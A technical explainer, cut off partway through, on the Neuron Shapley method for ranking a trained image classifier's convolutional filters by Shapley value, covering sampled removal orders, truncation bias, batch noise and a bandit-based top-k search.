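# Neuron Shapley: finding a network's most critical filters with sampling and bandits

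## Filters as players: what the score measures

Neuron Shapley ranks the parts of a trained neural network by how much each contributes to the network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) developed the method in *Neuron Shapley*, mainly for networks that classify images. Its scoring rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members produce together. Here the players are the parts of the network, what they produce is the network's performance, such as its accuracy, and each part's score is its share. In the best-known result, removing the 30 highest-scoring parts out of 17,216 from Inception-v3, an image classifier, reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing.

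The parts being scored are convolutional filters. A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, which the network slides across those grids. At every position the network multiplies the numbers under the block by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, with large values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge or a patch of bright colour. A layer has tens or hundreds of filters, and their channels are the input to the next layer's filters. The final layer turns the last channels into one number per class, and the class with the highest number is the network's answer.

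A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on labelled images and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce its errors. The weights are fixed once training stops, so a trained network is a list of numbers together with the rules for applying them. Ghorbani and Zou studied a copy of Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It classified about 74% of the test images correctly.

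The experiments in *Neuron Shapley* (2020) always score filters, each of which is one output channel of a convolutional layer. Ghorbani and Zou call these filters "neurons", which is unfortunate, because a neuron usually means a single number inside a network and one filter produces a whole grid of them. A referee made this complaint in the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper.

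You can measure what a filter contributes by removing it and seeing what changes. Biologists have long done the same with genes and nerve cells. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed experiments in which researchers destroyed a nematode's sensory neurons with a laser and then counted how often the animal still reached an attractant. Biologists call this ablation, and machine learning researchers have adopted the term.

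### The game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every group of them. Here the players are the network's $n$ filters, and $N$ is the set of all of them. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$, and its value $V(S)$ is the network's performance when the filters in $S$ work normally and the rest are removed. So $V(N)$ is the performance of the intact network, and $V(\emptyset)$ is its performance with every filter removed.

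$V$ can be almost any function that takes a network and returns a number, such as accuracy on a batch of images, the loss, the recall for one class, or the difference in accuracy between two groups of people. The method treats $V$ as a black box and needs no gradients. A filter's importance is therefore defined only for a given $V$ and a given set of images.

Neuron Shapley keeps the weights of the remaining filters fixed when others are removed. Ghorbani and Zou explain that even a short round of retraining for every $S$ would take too much computation. $V(S)$ therefore measures how well weights trained with every filter present work when some filters are missing, rather than how well a smaller network could do after retraining. In *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019), Stier, Gianini and colleagues pruned small networks for recognising handwritten digits and retrained them briefly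 after each round. Down to about twelve of the original forty hidden neurons, it made little difference whether they removed the neurons with the lowest scores, those with the smallest weights or neurons picked at random, because the remaining neurons compensated for the missing ones. Neuron Shapley does not allow for this recovery, so a filter can score highly because the trained network depends on it, even if a retrained network could do the task without it.

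### The Shapley value

Start with no filters working and add them back one at a time, in some order, noting the change in $V$ at each step. The change when filter $i$ joins the coalition $S$, which is $V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)$, is the filter's marginal contribution to $S$. It depends on what is already there. A filter that detects stripes may add nothing until some later filter is present to make use of stripes. Lloyd Shapley's proposal, from 1953, was to average over every possible order:

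$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the filters, and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of filters that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders share the same set of predecessors: for a given $S$ there are $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them, because the filters before $i$ can come in any order and so can the filters after it. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the same quantity as a sum over coalitions:

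$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The weights are explicit in this second version. Each coalition size from zero to $n-1$ gets a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, too many to compute exactly for thousands of filters, but the average over orders can be estimated by sampling.

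The usual reason for choosing this average over others is that it satisfies four axioms. A filter that doesn't change $V$ in any coalition it joins, such as one whose weights are all zero, should score zero. Two filters that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them should score the same (symmetry). If $V$ is the sum of two measures $V_1$ and $V_2$, a filter's score for $V$ should be the sum of its scores for $V_1$ and $V_2$ (additivity). Ghorbani and Zou illustrate additivity with hospitals that are not allowed to share their patients' data. Each hospital can compute the scores on its own test set, and the developer can add them up. The scores of all the filters should also add up to the total that the players have to divide (efficiency).

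Ghorbani and Zou list the first three as desirable properties and build efficiency into the task by asking for a partition of the total. Without efficiency the answer would not be unique, because doubling every score would preserve the other three properties.

Ghorbani and Zou adapt their proof of uniqueness from Shapley's. The proof starts with a game for each non-empty set $R$ of filters, whose value is 1 when every member of $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Filters outside $R$ score 0 by the zero-contribution property, members of $R$ score equally by symmetry, and each member's score is $1/|R|$ by efficiency. Any $V$ is a weighted sum of such games plus a constant, so additivity determines the scores for $V$ too.

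That constant deserves attention, because it is where the paper's notation slips. Along any single order the marginal contributions form a telescoping sum: every intermediate value of $V$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends survive. The scores therefore add up to

$$\sum_{i \in N}\phi_i = V(N) - V(\emptyset)$$

whereas Ghorbani and Zou write $V(N)$ alone. The two agree only if a network without working filters scores zero. Textbook game theory avoids the issue by stipulating that the empty coalition is worth nothing, as Kaufman and colleagues do in their definition. Stier and colleagues get there by subtraction, defining the payoff of a coalition as its accuracy minus the accuracy of the empty one. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, use plain accuracy as the payoff and simply take the empty coalition's value to be zero, which accuracy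 does not guarantee.

On ImageNet the slip is harmless. A network whose filters all produce constants gives every image the same answer, and with a thousand classes that answer is right about once in a thousand times. The slip matters more with two classes. SqueezeNet, the second network in the paper, classifies faces by gender with 98.0% accuracy on a test set whose classes split roughly 40 to 60. A constant answer is then right about 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the class, so the scores of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters add up to about 0.58 or 0.38, not 0.98. The ranking is unaffected, since a constant added to $V$ cancels out of every marginal contribution, but anyone who reads a score as a fraction of the network's accuracy will get the fraction wrong.

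The properties seem to hold for neural networks even though accuracy can fall when a filter joins a coalition, and even though two groups of filters can achieve less together than the sum of what they achieve apart. Stier and colleagues, and Adamczewski and Park, suggest as a further objection that some of the properties fail for these reasons. But the telescoping sum works whether $V$ rises or falls along the way, and the other properties follow from the formula for any function $V$. Filters whose presence lowers performance on average get negative scores. In the worm experiments, one pair of sensory neurons had a negative score, and on average the animals did better at finding the attractant without it.

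### An example with three filters

Suppose that a network has only three filters. A and B detect the same thing, and either of them suffices: $V$ is 0.6 if A or B is present (or both), plus 0.3 if C is present. The intact network scores 0.9 and the empty one 0. There are six orders in which to add the filters, with these marginal contributions:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
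| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Whichever of A and B comes first is credited with the full 0.6, and each comes first in half of the orderings. All three Shapley values are 0.3, and they add up to 0.9.

The leave-one-out score, which takes much less computation, is the drop in performance when one filter is removed from the otherwise intact network, $V(N) - V(N\setminus\{i\})$. A and B each score 0 because the other is still there, and C scores 0.3. The three scores add up to 0.3, which leaves two thirds of the network's performance unattributed. Someone who pruned the network based on these scores would delete both A and B, reducing its accuracy to 0.3.

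The leave-one-out score is the term of the Shapley sum in which $S$ contains every filter except $i$, and that term has weight $1/n$. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses this connection to present leave-one-out pruning as part of a more general Shapley framework. Biologists knew the weakness of removing one element at a time well before anyone scored the filters of an image classifier. Kaufman and colleagues note that single gene knockouts often have little visible effect, and give duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions as possible reasons. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that single lesions are inadequate for understanding even simple neuronal systems.

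A filter's Shapley value is an average over coalitions of every size, so it does not predict the damage from removing that filter, or a particular group of filters, from the intact network. In the same three-filter example, each filter has a score of 0.3, but the network loses nothing if A is removed and 0.3 if C is removed. It loses 0.6 if A and B are both removed, but only 0.3 if A and C are.

A score of zero also doesn't show that a filter is idle, as one of the NeurIPS referees pointed out. To illustrate how their formula handles interactions, Ghorbani and Zou describe two filters that help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. If accuracy is 0.7 with both or neither and 0.5 with exactly one, the first filter to be added contributes −0.2 and the second +0.2. Each filter is added first in half of the orders, so both score exactly zero. The formula does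 take every coalition into account, as they say, but it averages over them to give one number, and here the average hides the whole interaction.

### How to remove a filter

The discussion so far has assumed that a filter can be removed from a network, but the next layer still needs an input in place of the filter's output. The simplest substitute is a grid of zeros. Ghorbani and Zou instead fixed the output at its mean over a set of validation images, a procedure known as mean ablation. This removes the channel's information about the current image but keeps the average signal to the next layer as it was during training. Zeros would also shift that average, so part of any drop in accuracy might come from the shift rather than the loss of information.

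The released code for *Neuron Shapley* does this only approximately. To see why, one has to follow a number through a layer of Inception-v3. The filter's weighted sum $x$ first passes through batch normalisation, an operation that Ioffe and Szegedy, in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to keep the inputs of each layer in a stable range while training changes the layers before it. In a trained network the operation amounts to

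$$y = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance that the network stored during training, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\beta$ is a learned offset. (Many networks also multiply by a learned scale, but the default settings in TensorFlow's *tf.contrib.layers.batch_norm* leave it out.) Then comes the activation function, which in Inception-v3 replaces every negative $y$ with zero and lets positive values through. Only after this step does the channel go on to the next layer.

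To remove a filter, the code sets its weights to zero, its stored mean to zero and its stored variance to one, and leaves the offset $\beta$ alone. With zero weights, $x$ is zero for every image, so $y$ equals $\beta$. If the stored mean weren't reset, the channel would be stuck at an arbitrary value far from its usual range. $\beta$ is a sensible constant because subtracting $\mu$ centres the signal on zero and adding the offset moves the centre to $\beta$. This makes $\beta$ the filter's mean output, to the extent that the stored mean matches the images in use. But it is the mean *before* the activation function.

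Fixing $y$ at its mean can make the mean after the activation function quite different from that in the intact network. If a filter's $y$ is −1 half the time and +1 the other half, its mean is 0, so the code fixes $y$ at 0 and the next layer receives 0. In the intact network, the next layer receives 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the mean is 0.5. In general, the mean of the activated values is never below the activation of the mean, and the two are equal only if $y$ never changes sign. If $y$ follows a bell curve with a variance of one, which is roughly what normalisation without a scale factor is meant to produce, the gap is largest at $\beta = 0$, where it is about 0.4, and it is below 0.01 once $\beta$ is at least two units from zero.

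For any filter with a zero or negative offset, then, the code sends zeros to the next layer, which is what Ghorbani and Zou meant to avoid. Their stated reason, keeping the average of the propagated signal intact, applies to the value after activation, although "output" in the paper could be read as the value before activation, which would match the code. They did not compare the two constants, so we don't know how much the scores depend on the choice. If a few filters do dominate, the top of the ranking would probably survive a change of constant, but the middle might not.

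### What was new in 2020

Earlier studies had scored the units of neural networks by their Shapley values. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* set out a Shapley analysis of networks under multiple lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, extended it to evolved controllers, with up to 100 neural elements, for simulated agents that searched for food. Leon (2014), in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, used the scores for pruning. He removed the units that contributed least, several at a time if possible, and then fine-tuned the rest. His networks were tiny, and according to Stier and colleagues, at most four hidden neurons sufficed on each of his test problems. Their own study, which first appeared in 2018, scored the forty neurons of a single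 hidden layer.

Ghorbani and Zou went from forty units to 17,216 and put the filters of all layers into one game. Adamczewski and Park had ranked convolutional filters a year earlier, but with a separate game for each layer. Suppose an early filter P detects stripes, a later filter Q turns stripes into evidence for a zebra, and the pair adds 0.4 to accuracy while neither adds anything without the other. If each layer has its own game, P and Q each earn the full 0.4, because the other filter is always intact. Their scores then add up to 0.8 for an improvement of 0.4, and they aren't comparable with the scores of filters in other layers. In a single game, P and Q share the credit and receive 0.2 each.

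The drawback of using a single game is its size, and most of the paper's technical work goes into making it feasible to compute. One NeurIPS referee thought that using Shapley values to rank hidden units was no longer very novel, and considered the algorithm for finding the highest-ranking players the paper's major contribution.

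## Sampling removal orders and stopping early

Computing the Shapley values of Inception-v3's filters exactly would require measuring $V$ for every coalition. With 17,216 filters there are $2^{17216}$ coalitions, a number with 5,183 digits, and each would need its own run of the network over a batch of images. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game, although some games have a structure that allows a shortcut.

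Game theorists ran into this problem with far fewer players. In the US Electoral College each state is a player with a fixed number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. If the states join one at a time, only the state that completes the majority makes a difference. Its Shapley value is therefore the share of orders in which it is the one to do so. With 51 players there are more than $10^{66}$ orders. RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*, a memorandum that Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley wrote in 1960, estimated the values by Monte Carlo sampling, which means taking the average over a random sample instead of over all cases. Two years later Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, found a way to compute them exactly, and the results confirmed the earlier conclusion that the system favours large states. (Ghorbani and Zou cite this exact calculation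 when they introduce Monte Carlo estimation, though they presumably meant the earlier memorandum.)

An exact method was possible there because a coalition's worth depends only on its total number of votes. A network has no such simple rule, but sampling works without one. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, analysed sampling for cooperative games in general. "Polynomial" means that the amount of computation grows as a power of the number of players, whereas for the exact calculation it doubles with every player added.

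### One removal order at a time

Neuron Shapley begins by drawing a random order of all the filters and a random batch of images, 128 of them in the case of Inception-v3. It measures $V$ for the intact network on that batch, removes the first filter in the order and measures $V$ again. The drop is that filter's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. Then it removes the second filter, with the first still missing, and records the next drop, and so on down the order. Afterwards it restores the network and starts again with a new order and a new batch. After $T$ orders, the estimate for filter $i$ is the average of its drops:

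$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V_t(S_t^i \cup \{i\}) - V_t(S_t^i)\right]$$

Here $S_t^i$ is the set of filters still working after the removal of $i$ in order $t$, and $V_t$ is the performance on that order's batch. This procedure removes filters from a full network, whereas the definition of the Shapley value added them to an empty one. The average is the same because every removal order read backwards is an order of addition with the same coalitions and marginal contributions.

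In the three-filter network from the previous section, A and B can replace each other. Removing A, then B, then C takes $V$ from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so the drops are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. Removing them in reverse order gives drops of 0.3 for C, 0 for B and 0.6 for A. Each filter's average over the two orders is 0.3, which in this case is its exact Shapley value. Pairing each order with its reverse is one of the standard ways to reduce sampling error that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Neuron Shapley instead draws its orders independently.

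Measuring each drop requires the value of $V$ before and after the removal. The value after one removal is also the value before the next, so one complete order measures all $n$ filters with $n+1$ evaluations. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 orders for Inception-v3. Completing every order would have required about 52 million evaluations of $V$, most of them measuring the accuracy of a network that no longer worked.

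### Stopping once the network has failed

Truncation avoids those evaluations. When performance falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops going through the order and records a marginal contribution of zero for every filter it hasn't yet removed.

Ghorbani and Zou had used truncation a year earlier, in *What is your data worth?* (2019), to score training data. There, the players are training examples, and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the examples in $S$, so each evaluation requires training a model. They started each order with no data and added the examples one by one. Each added example changes the model less as the training set grows, so they stopped when $V$ came within a small tolerance of its value for the complete data set. They based the tolerance on how much $V$ varies across resampled test sets.

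Stopping early skips the large coalitions when valuing training data but the small ones when valuing filters, because a network with most of its filters missing performs no better than one with no filters. Neuron Shapley therefore starts from the full network, so that it evaluates the informative coalitions first and can stop when only uninformative ones remain.

The evidence for stopping early comes from removing each network's filters in 100 random orders. Removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 doesn't change its accuracy, but removing about 10% of its filters, or roughly 1,700, breaks it. SqueezeNet fails after losing about a fifth of its filters, or roughly 600 of 2,976.

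These curves don't show why the networks fail. A random tenth of Inception-v3's filters includes on average three of the 30 highest-scoring ones, so the damage may come partly from losing a few important filters and partly from losing many ordinary ones. The method of removal could also contribute. As the previous section explained, the released code can shift a channel's average when it removes the filter, and 1,700 such shifts may do damage beyond the loss of information.

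It isn't entirely clear which threshold Ghorbani and Zou used. Their implementation appendix gives an accuracy of 20% for Inception-v3 and 60% for SqueezeNet, but their truncation appendix gives 10% without naming the network. The 10% figure can't be right for SqueezeNet, which still scores about 40% or more when it is broken, so no order would ever have stopped early. The released code for Inception-v3 has a third rule, which stops an order once accuracy has been no more than 20 percentage points above chance on six checks in a row. Chance is 0.1%, so this threshold is 20.1%, and the published scores for Inception-v3 probably come from a threshold of about 20%.

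Most orders for Inception-v3 ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, which saves more than 90% of the evaluations that complete orders would require. For SqueezeNet, the removal curves suggest a saving closer to 80%, or a factor of five, which is less than the "order of magnitude" the paper mentions.

### Which coalitions count

Truncation has a large effect on what the score measures. Suppose for simplicity that every order ended after exactly $m = 1{,}500$ of the $n = 17{,}216$ removals. A filter is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so its chance of being among the first 1,500 is $m/n$, or about 9%. In the other 91% of orders the algorithm never removes it and records a zero. If $\bar d_i$ is the filter's average drop in the orders that do reach it, then

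$$\hat\phi_i \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\bar d_i + \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)\cdot 0 \approx 0.09\,\bar d_i$$

The score is thus about 0.09 times the filter's average effect in a network that has already lost between 0 and 1,499 other filters. If removing a filter from such a network lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average, its score is about 0.009. With 3,000 orders, each filter gets only about 260 actual measurements, or fewer if the bandit stops sampling it before the end.

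Another formula for the Shapley value, which Mitchell and colleagues take from work by Guillermo Owen in 1972, makes it easier to see which coalitions these are. Keep each of the other filters with probability $q$, independently of the rest, and let $e_i(q)$ be the average marginal contribution of filter $i$ to the coalitions that result. Then

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

At $q = 1$ all the other filters are present, so $e_i(1)$ is the leave-one-out score. At $q = 0$ the filter joins an empty network. The full Shapley value weights every $q$ from 0 to 1 equally, but truncation after 1,500 removals keeps only the range from about 0.91 to 1. The truncated version therefore averages over networks quite close to the one that the leave-one-out score uses.

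This matters for redundant filters such as A and B. Suppose A, B and C are in a network of 17,216 filters, and the network fails after 1,500 random removals. Until then, losing both A and B lowers performance by 0.6 and losing C lowers it by 0.3, whatever else is missing. Each filter has a probability of 1,500/17,216, or about 0.087, of being removed before the failure. A gets credit only if the order removes B and then A before the failure. The probability of that is about half the square of 0.087, or 0.004, so A's score is about 0.002. C gets credit whenever the order removes it before the failure, so its score is about 0.026. All three filters had the same score in the three-filter network, but here C's score is more than ten times A's.

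The Shapley value still does better than the leave-one-out score because it ranks A and B above filters that do nothing, but its advantage is much smaller than the textbook example suggests. Truncation isn't the reason the advantage is small here. If the network really has stopped working after 1,500 removals, every later marginal contribution is zero, so a complete calculation would give the same scores. Averaging over coalitions of all sizes reveals redundancy only if the network still works at the sizes where both copies are likely to be missing.

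A later study, *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), deliberately restricted the coalitions when scoring the attention heads of multilingual language models. (An attention head is one of several parallel components in a layer, each of which combines information from different positions in the text.) The study ended each order when fewer than half of the heads remained, regardless of the model's performance, to bias the scores towards a head's effect in a mostly complete model. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who plans to remove only a few heads, but the resulting scores differ from Shapley values unless the omitted contributions are zero.

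### When a recorded zero is wrong

In the Electoral College, one can stop at the state that completes the majority without error, because further states add nothing to a coalition that has already won. For a network, recording zeros for the remaining filters causes no error if $V$ stays constant after the stop. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and drawing more orders won't remove the bias, because every new order leaves out the same kind of contribution.

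Contributions along a single order telescope, so the omitted ones add up to the value at which the algorithm stopped minus the value of the empty network. If the algorithm stops just below 20% accuracy and chance is 0.1%, the omitted contributions add up to nearly 0.2. All the contributions in the order total about 0.74, so up to 27% of the credit is not assigned to any filter. With a threshold of 10%, up to 13% would be unassigned. The scores therefore no longer satisfy the efficiency property.

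They also lose additivity, because a stopping rule based on performance can end the same removal order at different points for different measures. In the hospital example, each hospital would truncate according to accuracy on its own test set, so their scores would generally not add up to the scores for the pooled data. A rule based only on the number of filters removed would preserve additivity, since it would stop at the same point for every measure.

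A lower total need not change the ranking. If a missing 0.2 were spread evenly over 17,216 filters, each would lose about 0.00001. The risk is greater for filters that matter mainly when many others are gone, such as a backup that becomes useful only after several others have been removed. Truncation can give them a score near zero even if their Shapley value is substantial.

The bound also applies only to the total contribution left in the removal order, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, which uses truncation to score the parts of a "skill", a document of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. Single contributions can be larger than that total if they cancel out. For example, once SqueezeNet is broken, it gives every face the same answer, but that answer can change as it loses more filters. When it changes from the more common class to the less common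 one, accuracy drops from 60% to 40%, and the filter removed at that moment gets a marginal contribution of 0.2. If the answer later changes back, another filter gets −0.2. The exact Shapley value includes these changes, although they don't reflect how the network recognises faces, so leaving them out may be an advantage here.

A temporary dip below the threshold can also cause an error. Some filters do harm, and removing one of them might bring the network back above the threshold. The algorithm printed in *Neuron Shapley* misses any such recovery because it ends the order at the first value below the threshold. The released code makes this mistake less likely by using six checks in a row.

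The size of the bias depends on the game. In their study of training data, Ghorbani and Zou reported that truncation greatly reduced computation without significant bias. *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020) valued the data that companies contribute to forecasts of demand in Chicago. It found that ending an order at 95% of the full value made the calculation 16 times faster but doubled the percentage error. Neither result carries over to filters, because both studies left out only the last small gains near the top of the curve, whereas Neuron Shapley leaves out everything below 20% accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou don't report how much truncation alone changes the filters' scores.

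### Noise from small batches

Even when the algorithm does measure a drop, the measurement is coarse, because accuracy on 128 images can change only in steps of $1/128$, or about 0.0078. The average Shapley value is the total of 0.74 divided by 17,216 filters, or about 0.00004, so the smallest nonzero change in a single measurement is about 180 times the average value. Removing an ordinary filter will usually leave accuracy unchanged or shift it by an image or two in either direction.

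The noise would be far worse if the algorithm drew new images for every measurement. For a network that is right 74% of the time, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.039 across batches, and the difference between two independent batches has a standard deviation of about 0.055, seven times the effect of a single image. Neuron Shapley keeps the same 128 images for the whole order, so an image that is hard for the network before a removal is usually still hard after it and cancels out of the difference. Li and colleagues reuse the tasks on which they test an agent for the same reason. Because each order gets a new batch, the average over many orders still reflects the whole pool, which for Inception-v3 is 25,000 validation images.

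A rough calculation shows how much noise remains. Suppose that each removal of a certain filter changes the result for exactly one image in the batch, and is equally likely to make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the filter is useless on average. After 260 measurements, the sum of its recorded changes has a standard deviation of $0.0078 \times \sqrt{260}$, or about 0.13. Dividing by 3,000 orders gives a standard error of 0.00004, which is as large as the average Shapley value. On these assumptions, 3,000 orders are not enough to distinguish an average filter from a useless one.

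Important filters are much easier to recognise. If removing a filter from a lightly damaged network always lowers accuracy by five percentage points, the filter scores about 0.0044, roughly a hundred times that standard error. The larger source of error for these filters is how often they are measured. Most filters are measured between 230 and 290 times in 3,000 orders, depending on how often they happen to be among the first 1,500 removed. The average includes the zeros recorded when a filter isn't measured, so a filter measured more often gets a higher score even if its effect is the same each time. This variation alone gives the score a standard error of about 6%, which can swap filters with similar scores but can't bring an ordinary filter to the top.

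## Using a bandit to find the top k

The sampling so far uses as much computation on a useless filter as on a critical one. This is wasteful if the goal is to list the 100 highest-scoring filters, because it is enough to know that the other 17,116 score lower, without knowing by how much. Ghorbani and Zou therefore added a rule from research on multi-armed bandits that selects, after every removal order, which filters to measure in the next one. They named the complete estimator Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley, or TMAB-Shapley.

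### Filters as slot machines

"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and can learn which pays best only by playing them. Usually the gambler wants to win as much as possible along the way, so every play of a poor machine is a loss. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) distinguishes this from pure exploration, in which the gambler plays for a while, then names the machine that seems best, and is judged only on that choice.

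Keeping losses low during play conflicts with identifying the best machine at the end. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and Munos (2008) proved a lower bound on the error of the final choice that rises as the losses during play fall. A gambler who earns well soon stops playing the second-best machine, so collects too little evidence to rule it out.

Neuron Shapley is a case of pure exploration. Each filter is an arm, and its reward is its marginal contribution in a random removal order, so its average reward is its Shapley value (apart from the effect of truncation). Measuring a filter uses computation, but the rewards themselves are not a payoff to maximize. The task is top-k identification, which means finding the $k$ filters with the highest averages in as few measurements as possible. Later work on finding the highest Shapley values, such as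 *SHAP@k* (2023) and *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025), sets up the problem the same way.

Ghorbani and Zou believed they were the first to use a bandit to estimate Shapley values. One referee pointed them to a 2019 report on the Australian Renewable Energy Agency's website that discusses a similar approach, but the claim is still in the published paper.

### One round of the algorithm

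The algorithm takes the filters, the performance measure $V$, the number $k$, a truncation threshold, a failure probability $\delta$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It sets every filter's estimate to zero and puts all the filters in the active set, which holds the filters that still need measuring. Then it repeats the following round until the active set is empty.

The algorithm works through one random removal order, truncating as in the previous section, but records contributions only for the filters in the active set. Each new contribution updates that filter's running mean and variance, which require storing only a count, a sum and a sum of squares.

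From the mean, the variance and the count, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each filter, which is a range that should contain the filter's true average with high probability. It then looks up the $k$-th largest of the current estimates. Call this number $\theta$. If a filter's interval lies entirely above $\theta$, the filter probably belongs to the top $k$, and if it lies entirely below, the filter probably doesn't. The new active set contains the filters whose intervals still include $\theta$. With $c_i$ for half the width of filter $i$'s interval, the condition for staying in it is

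$$|\hat\phi_i - \theta| < c_i - \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ lets the algorithm stop without resolving differences too small to matter. Without it, the search would never end if two filters on either side of the top-$k$ cutoff had exactly the same Shapley value.

The following example has four filters, D to G, and $k = 2$. The numbers are invented, but the half-widths of 0.0075 and 0.0020 are about what the formula in the next subsection gives after 1,000 and 4,000 orders. To keep the table small, the algorithm in this example updates the active set only at those two points. The tolerance is 0.0001.

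| Filter | Estimate, first update | Interval | Active? | Estimate, second update | Interval | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0300 | 0.0225 to 0.0375 | no | 0.0300 | unchanged | no |
| E | 0.0088 | 0.0013 to 0.0163 | yes | 0.0083 | 0.0063 to 0.0103 | yes |
| F | 0.0083 | 0.0008 to 0.0158 | yes | 0.0084 | 0.0064 to 0.0104 | yes |
| G | 0.0012 | −0.0063 to 0.0087 | no | 0.0012 | unchanged | yes |

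At the first update the second-largest estimate is E's, so $\theta$ is 0.0088. D's interval lies above $\theta$ and G's lies below, so only E and F stay active. The algorithm measures only these two in the next 3,000 orders. By the second update F's estimate is larger than E's, and $\theta$ has dropped to 0.0084. G's old interval now includes $\theta$, so G becomes active again. About 30 more measurements of G will narrow its interval enough to exclude $\theta$.

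D is the most important filter by far, yet the algorithm stops measuring it as early as it stops measuring G. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) misdescribe this behavior in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, which uses the same kind of search to choose which filters to freeze when a network learns a new task, so that it doesn't forget the old one. Their rule, like the original, gives more samples to filters close to the $k$-th place, but they write that it gives more samples to neurons with high estimated scores, as a gambler trying to win would.

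*Shapley Head Pruning* used the search to separate harmful attention heads from the rest. This in effect fixes $\theta$ at zero, so most of the sampling goes to heads whose effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Skipped filters

The algorithm still removes a filter outside the active set when its turn comes, but doesn't measure the drop in performance. It can't skip the filter entirely, as a gambler can skip a slot machine, because the coalitions have to stay random. If inactive filters always stayed in place, the active ones would be measured in networks with too few filters missing.

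Skipping inactive filters means that the next active one needs an extra evaluation of $V$. Suppose that D and E are inactive, F is active, and the order is D, E, F. The algorithm removes D and E without measuring performance, so it has to evaluate $V$ both before and after removing F. If no filters were skipped, it would already have the first value. The printed algorithm doesn't account for this and uses a value that it never computed, which is probably why a referee told Ghorbani and Zou that it was "ill-defined". The released script for one removal order, *cb_run.py*, correctly clears the stored value after a skipped filter and measures again at the next active one.

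If a fraction $p$ of the filters is active, the algorithm can skip evaluating $V$ at a given point in the order only when the filters just before and just after that point are both inactive. It therefore still has to make a fraction $1 - (1-p)^2$ of the evaluations, which is 75% when half the filters are active and 19% when a tenth are.

The script also checks for truncation only at active filters. An order ends after six low readings in a row, which take six removals when all filters are active. If only 100 of the 17,216 filters were active, the checks would be about 170 removals apart, and the order would continue for roughly a thousand removals after the network had failed. This adds little computation, since each check needs at most two evaluations, but it means the stopping rule changes slightly during a run.

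### How wide the intervals are

For the half-width $c_i$, Ghorbani and Zou use an empirical Bernstein bound, in the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, had derived:

$$c_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}} + \frac{7R}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i - 1}$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of orders in which filter $i$ was active, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its recorded contributions, and $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions. "Empirical" means that the formula uses the sample variance, because the true variance is unknown.

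The first term is the usual sampling error, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the contributions and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Requiring more certainty, through a smaller $\delta$, widens the interval only slowly because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm.

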